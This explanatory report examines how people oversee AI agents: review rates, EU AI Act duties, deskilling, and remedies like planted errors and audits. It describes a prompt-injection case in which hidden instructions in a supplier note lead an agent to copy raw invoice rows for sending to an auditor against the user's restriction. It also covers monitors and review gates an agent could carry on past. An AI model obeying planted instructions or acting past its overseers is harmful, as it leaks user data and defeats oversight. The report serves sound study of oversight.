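Pistillo and colleagues combine Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a separate publication on the pace of AI development to estimate how many transcripts people review. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, which is 0.00005% to 0.0001% of the total. Pistillo and colleagues also infer from a March 2026 report that OpenAI sent between 0.001% and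 0.01% of its internal coding sessions to a person for review.

These figures count only transcripts that reach people whose job is to look for dangerous or misaligned behaviour. They exclude engineers who read an agent's code before using it, and the Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform. The share reviewed can also fall while reviewers do the same amount of work. If they keep reading 50 transcripts a week while agents produce ten times as many as before, the share falls by 90%.

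Reviewers can't read every transcript closely at this scale. At four minutes each, the 100,000 flagged transcripts alone would occupy about 167 full-time reviewers, and 50 million would need more than 80,000. Anthropic uses automated filtering and summaries to choose the 50. Whether this works depends on how many real problems remain after each stage. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human stage at either company. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

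An agent can keep running long after a person starts reviewing its behaviour. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run ended only 2.5 hours after that. A serious incident could also produce more flags than reviewers can handle quickly. Pistillo and colleagues note that 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week, though they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

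Pistillo and colleagues blame competition for much of the pressure to remove people. They argue that a process can go only as fast as its slowest stage, so human review takes up a larger share of the total time as the other stages speed up. If a project takes eight hours of coding and two of review, cutting the review to half an hour saves 15% of the total time. If agents reduce the coding to one hour, the same cut halves the total, from three hours to one and a half. This gives companies an incentive to cut review, but they don't show that either company did so for this reason.

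### What EU law requires, and when

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, mainly addresses providers. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, interpret its outputs, override or reverse them, and intervene. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

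Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to take technical and organisational measures to use them according to their instructions (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). Deployers must also monitor how the systems operate and assign oversight to people who have support as well as competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, but in July the EU postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites delays in preparing technical standards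 and setting up national authorities.

Many agents will fall outside these rules even then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act has no legal category for agents and that the duties depend on what a system is used for. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, while an ordinary coding agent generally isn't, so Article 14 would not govern most approval prompts in Claude Code. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

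Monitoring can probably satisfy Article 14 in many cases. The article requires people to be able to understand, override and stop a system, but doesn't generally require them to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because the duties don't apply yet, no court has tested how much monitoring is enough.

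Timing is likely to matter a great deal. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects applicants by email immediately, and a recruiter reads a summary every Friday. She can correct the agent's future behaviour, but a rejected applicant may already have taken another job. If the agent held each rejection for two days so that she could examine and reverse it, the company would have a much stronger case that she oversees the agent's decisions, even if she opened only some of the files. She would still need enough time to review them. A deployer that gives one person 60 decisions an hour, each needing four minutes, will struggle to show that she has the support Article 26 requires, even if she clicks "approve" on every one.

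## Can people return to close checking, and what helps?

Passive monitoring works only if someone can return to close checking when it fails. Suppose in November, customers of the payments company start complaining of double charges, although every automated test still passes. The programmer stopped reading most of the agent's code months ago and now has to find the fault in it. She may be out of practice at reading code, or she may read it as well as ever but no longer know how the payment software fits together because the agent has rewritten so much of it.

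In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described two problems in industrial plants where automatic controls handle normal running and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent months watching the controls may be a beginner again. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because the process is already going wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training.

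The other problem is that someone who has only been monitoring lacks a feel for the current situation, and an emergency leaves no time to acquire it. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Practice can restore a lost skill, but an overseer who has lost track of the situation needs time to read, or a display that brings her up to date. To find out which its programmer needs, the company could give her faulty code from a project she has never seen and compare the share of faults she finds with the share she found in similar code in January. A lower share would suggest that she has lost skill. If she does as well as before on the unfamiliar code, but can't find faults in her own project until she has spent a day reading it, she has lost track of the project.

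Bainbridge relied on reasoning and on comparisons between experienced and inexperienced operators. She didn't measure the same people before and after automation. Her points about manual skill concern the size and timing of physical adjustments, which have little to do with reading code. Her points about knowledge are probably more relevant, since developers already struggle to follow code they didn't write.

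She also warned that automatic controls can hide a failure by compensating for it until they no longer can. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". An obvious failure gives people a reason to look closer, but the double charges become obvious only after customers have paid them.

### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

Lost skill is fairly easy to isolate in endoscopists, doctors who inspect the bowel with a camera, because each patient is new and the doctor can't have lost track of the situation as the programmer has. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

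The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

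The fall in detection is unlikely to be chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The records don't give the reason for the examination in 37% of cases, so the researchers couldn't fully check this.

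Even with the AI on, doctors detected adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which was below the old level. They may have lost some skill that the AI only partly made up for, or they may have been as skilled as before but busier or seeing healthier patients. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, hardly changed per examination.

Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing a marker on the screen may wait for one even when the AI is off. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a related explanation that they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest. Van de Sande and colleagues regard this as harmful only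 if nobody preserves the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as hypothesis-generating.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), reports a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The Norwegian figures in the table are the share of patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

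| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | Without it, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards, their detection rate was about the same as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout. This is the most direct evidence that people can return to unaided checking after months with an AI.

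It doesn't rule out a moderate loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish result. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), researchers who ran a long-term Japanese study report that doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance in later examinations without AI. But those doctors alternated between working with and without AI throughout, so the effects are hard to separate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Losing skill is therefore a real possibility for people who oversee agents, but nobody has established that it happens even to doctors.

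### Physicians who didn't notice a failing classifier

An overseer has to realise that she should step back in before she can do so. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when an AI gets worse and nobody tells them. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

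Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in an earlier validation, but had set its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

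Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. This didn't protect their accuracy, although the researchers expected it to. In the last block this group scored 52.1%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 64.6%. Scores varied so much between individuals that the gap could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The first group's initial judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout, so these participants could still recognise the sounds, and lost accuracy by switching to the AI's wrong answers.

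Some arithmetic helps explain why they switched. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | Chance the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

A doctor who believes the 96% figure should usually defer to the AI when they disagree. Forming her own judgement first shows her that they disagree, but not which of them is wrong, and the trial's procedure never revealed the right answer. Participants seem to have blamed themselves. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their first judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, although those judgements were as good as before.

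Based on the table, first judgements may also be more useful when pooled. A single doctor might not notice 4.5 disagreements in ten instead of 2.7, but a hospital that pooled 200 recordings would expect about 90 instead of 54, and could investigate. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to spot a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients.

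The trial was short, the AI always declined in the same order, and few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. A slower or patchier decline could be even harder to notice. But an agent's overseer often has evidence that these physicians lacked, such as a test she can run or a customer complaint.

### Remedies and the problems they address

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies from research on automation, attention and interface design. They point out that several, including breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits, don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so they can still work when that judgement is getting worse. The heart-sound trial supports preferring these remedies, since most participants didn't know they needed help. But few of the remedies on the full list have evidence from people who oversee agents.

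| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Tested with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors with feedback | Faults are rare, and reviewers never learn what they missed | No known test |
| Random audits | Nobody knows how many faults get through | No known test of the effect on reviewers |
| Escalation by stakes and reversibility | People receive too many requests to read | One short experiment, with no benefit |
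| Review of plans or whole batches of work | A single command shows too little | Usage records only |
| Displays of combined consequences | The evidence is scattered over many steps | Yes, with an uncertain result |
| Rotation | Attention fades | No known test |
| Protected practice | Skills fade | No known test |
| Reviewers who don't gain from approval | Approving pays better than objecting | No known test |

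### Planted errors with feedback

Researchers plant errors to measure detection, but a company can also use them to train reviewers. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a fake weapon to the picture of a real bag. The machine then shows a message saying whether the screener found the fake item, missed it, or raised an alarm when there was none (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

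This could help someone reviewing an agent's work by making faults less rare, giving her regular practice at finding them, and showing her the ones she missed, which she would normally never learn about. Feedback may be why participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved during the session, though practice alone might explain it.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep the operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. When errors are planted in an agent's work to keep a reviewer alert, telling her about each one right after her decision should prevent most of this loss of trust, since she then has no reason to blame the agent. A bigger difficulty is making the planted errors realistic enough that reviewers don't learn to tell them from real ones.

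Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, moved to other work or retrained. A single miss is weak evidence that any of these is needed, because a good reviewer who catches 80% of errors still misses one in five. Even 20 planted errors give only a rough score, since a reviewer who catches 70% in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. Hofer and Schwaninger likewise recommend combining data before judging an individual screener.

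### What random audits can find

In a random audit, somebody closely examines a sample of outputs that she didn't choose. Neither the usual reviewers nor the agent can predict which outputs she will open. If a share p of outputs is faulty, each output is faulty independently of the others, and the auditor never misses a fault, then:

probability of finding at least one fault in n checks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

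The subtracted term, (1 − p)ⁿ, is the chance that n outputs contain no faults. If 1% of outputs are faulty, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one fault, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. At four minutes each, 300 checks would take 20 hours, and most companies could spare that much time every month.

| Share of outputs with the fault | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% |
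| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Real auditors miss some faults. If the auditor catches only half the faults in the cases she checks, p in the formula becomes p/2, and 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of cases. Finding one fault doesn't show how common it is, though it gives the company a reason to look further.

An audit of this size is almost useless against a rare catastrophe. Suppose one output in 100,000 deletes a customer database, at a cost of $10 million. That is an average of $100 per output, 20 times the average cost of a fault that does $500 of damage in 1% of outputs. An audit of 300 outputs would probably miss it, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 300,000 checks, or 20,000 hours of reading. Even a successful audit might come too late, because the auditor reads the work after the agent has finished it.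 Preventing a rare disaster requires a limit or check on every dangerous action before the agent carries it out.

### Choosing what people see before the agent acts

A company can reserve human approval for actions that would do serious damage or that nobody can undo. If about eight of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are irreversible, a reviewer who spends four minutes on each would need about half an hour a day. Reviewing all 1,000 at that pace would take more than 66 hours.

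This protects only against actions that the company's filter recognises as dangerous. If the filter misses one irreversible action in ten, the agent will carry out almost one a day that nobody has seen. There is also little evidence that people decide better when they see fewer requests. Yan's participants did no better with fewer requests, though the session was short.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph by Jarmak (2026), also recommends extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time and always requiring approval for some actions. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate, which blocks any action the reviewer refuses, from an advisory review, after which the system can record the refusal and carry out the action anyway. A company can easily test which one it has by having a reviewer refuse a harmless action and checking whether the agent still carries it out.

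Reviewing plans instead of single commands gives people fewer decisions and more context for each. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than permission prompts, but nobody has compared how many errors people catch each way. Someone reviewing a plan also can't see what will go wrong after they approve it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person all the changes together. The person could then see where the agent departed from the plan, but this is safe only if the changes don't take effect until the person approves them.

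### Showing what a series of actions adds up to

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that neither plan review nor an ordinary approval prompt would catch. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The plan was fine, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

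Their proposed display shows a quotation of the user's original restriction alongside the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. She still has to judge whether the action breaks a rule, because the display doesn't indicate that.

The test used 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, split into four groups of 20 that each saw a different display. Each person approved or refused 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

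| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two rows are the fairest test of the new display because both groups had the same facts. People who saw the combined consequence approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 39 of 120 for those who saw the log. After adjustment, the new display did better by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the display may help a good deal or make no difference.

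Giving people the missing facts made a much larger difference than arranging them well. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower when people saw the full log instead of the short description, but decisions took more than twice as long. A reviewer with a queue of requests might not read the log at all.

The new display showed no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display. The sample is small, but help with piecing the evidence together should matter most in these cases.

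The statements that people saw in the experiment were also correct. In real use, an automated monitor would have to identify where each file came from, and in a separate test the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. People with the new display refused 72.5% of requests with this kind of violation. If they approved every request whose violation the monitor missed, they would refuse about 63%, no better than the 64% that people refused with the plain log. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a confident but wrong summary, and say that the next study should test whether reviewers notice the error.

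The monitor did much better when it blocked actions itself. In 120 simulated attack runs on each of two agents, blocking reduced the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. But when the monitor received only part of the record, blocking every uncertain case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. That seems a sensible use of a reviewer's time, but they haven't tested it.

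### Rotation, practice and independent reviewers

Rotation replaces a tired reviewer with a fresh one. It may help people who watch an agent live, since breaks helped Mackworth's observers. But it runs into Bainbridge's second problem, because each new reviewer needs time to learn what the agent has been doing. If that takes 15 minutes, hourly changes use up a quarter of reviewers' time, while changes every four hours use about 6%. Reviewers who skip this preparation won't understand what they are looking at, even if they are alert. Short breaks may be enough for people who read finished work at their own pace.

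Protected practice means regularly doing the work without the AI. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and added that if this was "laughable", they must have a simulator. van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off, and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. A programmer could write one payment change a week by hand. Doing this in her own project would maintain both her skill and her knowledge of the software, whereas an exercise on unrelated code would help only with skill. Bainbridge also noted that nobody can program a simulator with faults that nobody has thought of.

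The Polish study is a reason for caution about how well practice works. Of the 1,382 examinations in the study after the AI was introduced, doctors did 648, or 47%, without it. Few companies would schedule that much unaided work. If the doctors lost skill, that much practice didn't prevent it. If only their habits changed, they might need to practise searching the whole bowel systematically, which turning the AI off wouldn't ensure.

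Another way to keep reviewers in practice is to ask them to judge before they see the AI's answer. This didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound trial, but Schlicker and colleagues think it could still help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes extra time. It suits tasks with short answers better than tasks that produce a lot of code, because a reviewer can hardly write all that code herself before reading the agent's version.

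Assigning review to someone who doesn't gain from approval is the only one of these remedies that addresses motive. A programmer with a target of 24 changes a day has a reason to approve her agent's work that a colleague without the target lacks. But the colleague knows less about what the programmer asked for. In the invoice example, someone who had never heard of the "summary totals only" restriction would have no reason to refuse the request. An independent reviewer therefore needs the original instructions, time to read them, and the authority to stop the action. The programmer may still be the better reviewer for routine changes, and the company could save the colleague for the few actions that nobody can undo.

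## How far do findings from one study apply elsewhere?

On GitHub, reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less as they gained experience. The payments company may wonder whether its own programmers are doing the same. How far the GitHub study applies to them depends on what the company hopes to learn from it.

The weakest claim a study can support is that a mechanism exists, such as people no longer reading a prompt after seeing it many times. One careful experiment can show this, because the mechanism only has to occur somewhere. A stronger claim is that a change goes in a particular direction, such as approval rising with experience. The strongest is that the change has a particular size, such as the 6.7-point rise between the earlier and later halves of the GitHub reviews. The same size can be expected elsewhere only if almost everything that affects it is the same in both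 places.

### Which differences matter

A finding applies only where the conditions that produced it are present. People tend to miss rare targets, but errors aren't rare for a reviewer whose agent gets a third of its work wrong. Workload matters too, as people in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment became complacent only when they had other tasks.

Whether reviewers check more or less over time can depend on how soon they learn about mistakes and whether they have to fix them. Suppose two companies deploy the same agent. At one, a failed payment appears on the reviewer's screen within a minute, and she has to repair it herself. At the other, failures go to a complaints department that the reviewer never hears from. The first reviewer will probably check more closely after a few failures, while the second sees no failures and so has a reason to check less. A new version of the agent could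 reverse either trend by making more or fewer visible mistakes. Growing expertise could also hide a decline in attention, since a reviewer who is still learning the software may catch more errors each month even as her attention fades.

Almost any difference between settings can change the size of an effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. 82.2% said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where a mistake couldn't spread. These are self-reports, but they suggest that stakes and reversibility affect how much people check. It also matters how easy the work is to verify, because a reviewer can recalculate a total in seconds but may need a day to judge a legal argument.

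The size of an effect can vary a lot even within one study. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose by 9.1 points for GitHub's Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for OpenAI's Codex, and fell by 1.4 for Cursor. Among people who had reviewed at least two agents, however, the rise for Codex was 9.4 points. Small samples could explain most of these differences. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.8-point rise for Codex runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 9.6, so a company that uses Codex can't tell from this result whether to expect a rise.

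### Adjusting a result for a different mix of tasks

Suppose a study finds that after six months with an agent, the share of errors that reviewers miss has risen by 15 percentage points on low-stakes tasks and 2 points on high-stakes ones. If 80% of the tasks in the study were low-stakes, the average rise is:

0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 12.4 points

A workplace where only 20% of tasks are low-stakes would expect:

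0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 points

The company can do this only if the study reports separate figures for the two kinds of task, because it couldn't work out the 4.6 from the 12.4 alone.

A smaller rise can still cost more. The table is based on an assumed 100 errors in each place, split between low-stakes and high-stakes tasks in proportion to the number of each, and an assumed cost per missed error of $100 on a low-stakes task and $10,000 on a high-stakes one.

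| | Study | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on low-stakes tasks | 80 | 20 |
| Errors on high-stakes tasks | 20 | 80 |
| Extra low-stakes errors missed | 12 | 3 |
| Extra high-stakes errors missed | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Extra loss | $5,200 | $16,300 |

The workplace misses far fewer extra errors than the study's reviewers do, but loses about three times as much money.

The 4.6-point estimate is right only if nothing else differs, and something usually does. For example, the mix of tasks can change how people check. Suppose the study's reviewers had 200 minutes for every 100 tasks, and spent six minutes on each high-stakes task and one minute on each of the others. If the workplace's reviewers had the same 200 minutes but 80 high-stakes tasks, and still spent one minute on each of the others, they would have only 2.25 minutes for each high-stakes task. If their missed errors on those tasks then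 rose by 10 points instead of 2, the overall rise would be 11 points, nearly as large as in the study.

Low-stakes tasks may also go wrong more often than high-stakes ones. If they go wrong four times as often in this workplace, they account for half of its errors, and the expected rise is 8.5 points. Companies may also differ in what they count as a high-stakes task, such as a $500 refund at one and a drug prescription at another.

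### What the main agent studies can support

| Study | People | Setting | Duration | Outcome measured | Claim it can carry elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 400 repeat reviewers | Public GitHub projects | Up to about six months each | Approvals and comments | Direction, in similar projects |
| Anthropic's autonomy study | Claude Code users | The vendor's usage logs | Up to about five months | Manual approvals and interruptions | Direction, for similar products |
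| Anthropic's planted-command experiment | 1,053 paid testers | Test environment | One session | Dangerous commands blocked | People can approve clearly dangerous commands |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 people with at least basic Python skills | Laboratory | One session | Silent defects fixed | People can check work in ways that can't reveal the defect |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 experienced developers, 12 at Microsoft | Interviews | About an hour each | Descriptions of oversight | Certain tasks and shortcuts exist |
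| *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* | 17 people in 11 teams at Google | Interviews about a live deployment | Five-month deployment | Accounts of working with the agent | Some users want agents to earn autonomy |
| *Let the Agent Do It?* | 18 interviewees and 115 survey respondents | Volunteers at various employers | One interview or survey | Reported habits | Time pressure and familiarity can reduce checking |
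| Wang and colleagues | 647 customer service workers | Alibaba | 17 days | Customer ratings and repeat contacts | Direction, in similar call centres over a few weeks |

None of these studies both followed people for months and counted the errors they missed. The two that cover the longest periods of individual use counted approvals, and Anthropic's test of missed commands lasted one session. Only the Alibaba experiment measured what happened to customers.

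Most of the studies are about software, where agents are most common (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). An agent's mistakes are fairly easy to catch and undo in software, because programmers can run automated tests, see exactly what changed and usually restore the previous version. Someone overseeing an agent that emails customers may be able to do none of these. Public GitHub projects also differ from other software work, because many of their reviewers are volunteers with no manager setting output targets.

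The people in these studies also tend to be experienced. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users in well-resourced companies, and argue that less knowledgeable people probably face worse versions of the same problems. Their argument is plausible for finding faults, since advanced programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more silent defects than beginners. It is less convincing for workload, because a beginner is unlikely to run five agents at once. New users of Claude Code also approve more actions by hand, so they may check more of the agent's work while being less able to judge it.

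*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a single agent with employees of one large technology firm. The researchers themselves supplied the requirements and assumptions that the new interface displayed. A real product would have to identify these automatically and would sometimes get them wrong, so even the finding that participants found errors faster might not carry over.

Companies that sell agents run many of these studies because they own the logs and have access to the users. This gives them a commercial interest in the results, though they can limit its influence. Some of the agent's developers co-wrote the Google study, but separate researchers chose the interviewees and analysed the interviews, and the developers saw only anonymised quotes and final conclusions. This separation makes selective reporting less likely, but it doesn't make the sample more typical, since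 every team member had agreed to have the agent.

### Drivers who got used to partial automation

Research on driving includes video of the same people over several weeks, which most agent studies lack. In a car with partial automation, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, lent such cars to volunteers in studies with a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

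In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten of the volunteers drove a Volvo with the Pilot Assist system. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it, such as handling a phone, as they had been at the start. IIHS originally published "more than twice as likely" but corrected the figure after finding errors in how its researchers had coded the video. The correction still showed an increase in disengagement, but its size changed even though the drivers and video were the same.

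The direction of change was less consistent in a later study of 29 people, who each drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compares their first two weeks with their last two. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), two groups of ten became more distracted with experience, but a group of nine did not. Those nine were all frequent highway drivers, and their cars had newer software with updated attention reminders. The lead researcher, Ian Reagan, said the team couldn't be sure the software explained the difference.

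Throughout the month, the nine drivers whose attention did not decline were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. All three groups paid less attention with Pilot Assist, doing more distracting things than without it, but only two groups became less attentive over the month. A company that finds no decline among its reviewers should therefore check how well they were doing at the start.

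The choice of outcome measure can also reverse the apparent trend. IIHS describes another study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. If the car didn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms. From the first week to the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Video showed that drivers were looking away and taking both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder, although the escalations alone would suggest they had become more attentive. They had learned how soon they needed to nudge the wheel to avoid a stronger warning. The 64% figure is rough because there were only 72 escalations in the whole study.

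A user who clicks "approve" just to dismiss a prompt is acting much like a driver who nudges the wheel to stop a reminder. People overseeing agents are likely to learn the easiest way to satisfy a check, as drivers do. But the percentages from the driving studies almost certainly don't apply to agents, because a driver who looks away can crash and get hurt within seconds, whereas a reviewer can leave a code change until tomorrow, and someone else may suffer from her mistake. The driving studies also share the agent studies' main weakness, since they don't show how many crashes the lapses caused.

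### Caseworkers who overrode a faulty score

People don't always defer to a machine. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. For cases with the highest risk of a child's removal from home, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, so the researchers could see whether staff followed them.

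Staff paid attention to the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that belonged in the highest-risk category, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they didn't always follow it. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool placed in that category, but only 57% of those that the fault had put there by mistake. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, staff investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with about 30% of other cases in that range. They were less consistent at spotting scores that should have been lower.

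De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well because they could still read the original records, had time to do so, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, but they couldn't test these explanations. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) offers some support for the last one. At a child abuse hotline, less experienced workers' decisions matched the algorithm's scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had worked without it. Closer matching isn't necessarily worse, but a company whose reviewers have never done the work without an agent shouldn't count on them to override it as Allegheny's staff did.

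Staff in another county, Douglas County in Colorado, barely used their tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of recorded meetings where teams discussed 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see a risk score. The teams that could see the score discussed each case before opening it, and it changed only two decisions. One team decided against investigating a case that scored 19 out of 20 because it judged that the family's problems were old and the county had already looked into them.

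These caseworkers kept their own judgement, but they didn't evaluate the tool evenly. Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question a score that agreed with the team's view. The study also had no measure of whether the teams were right, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Two groups in the same profession, one in Allegheny and one in Douglas County, responded very differently to similar tools. Allegheny's supervisor rule and Douglas County's practice of discussing a case first might explain the difference, but the counties also differed in many other ways.

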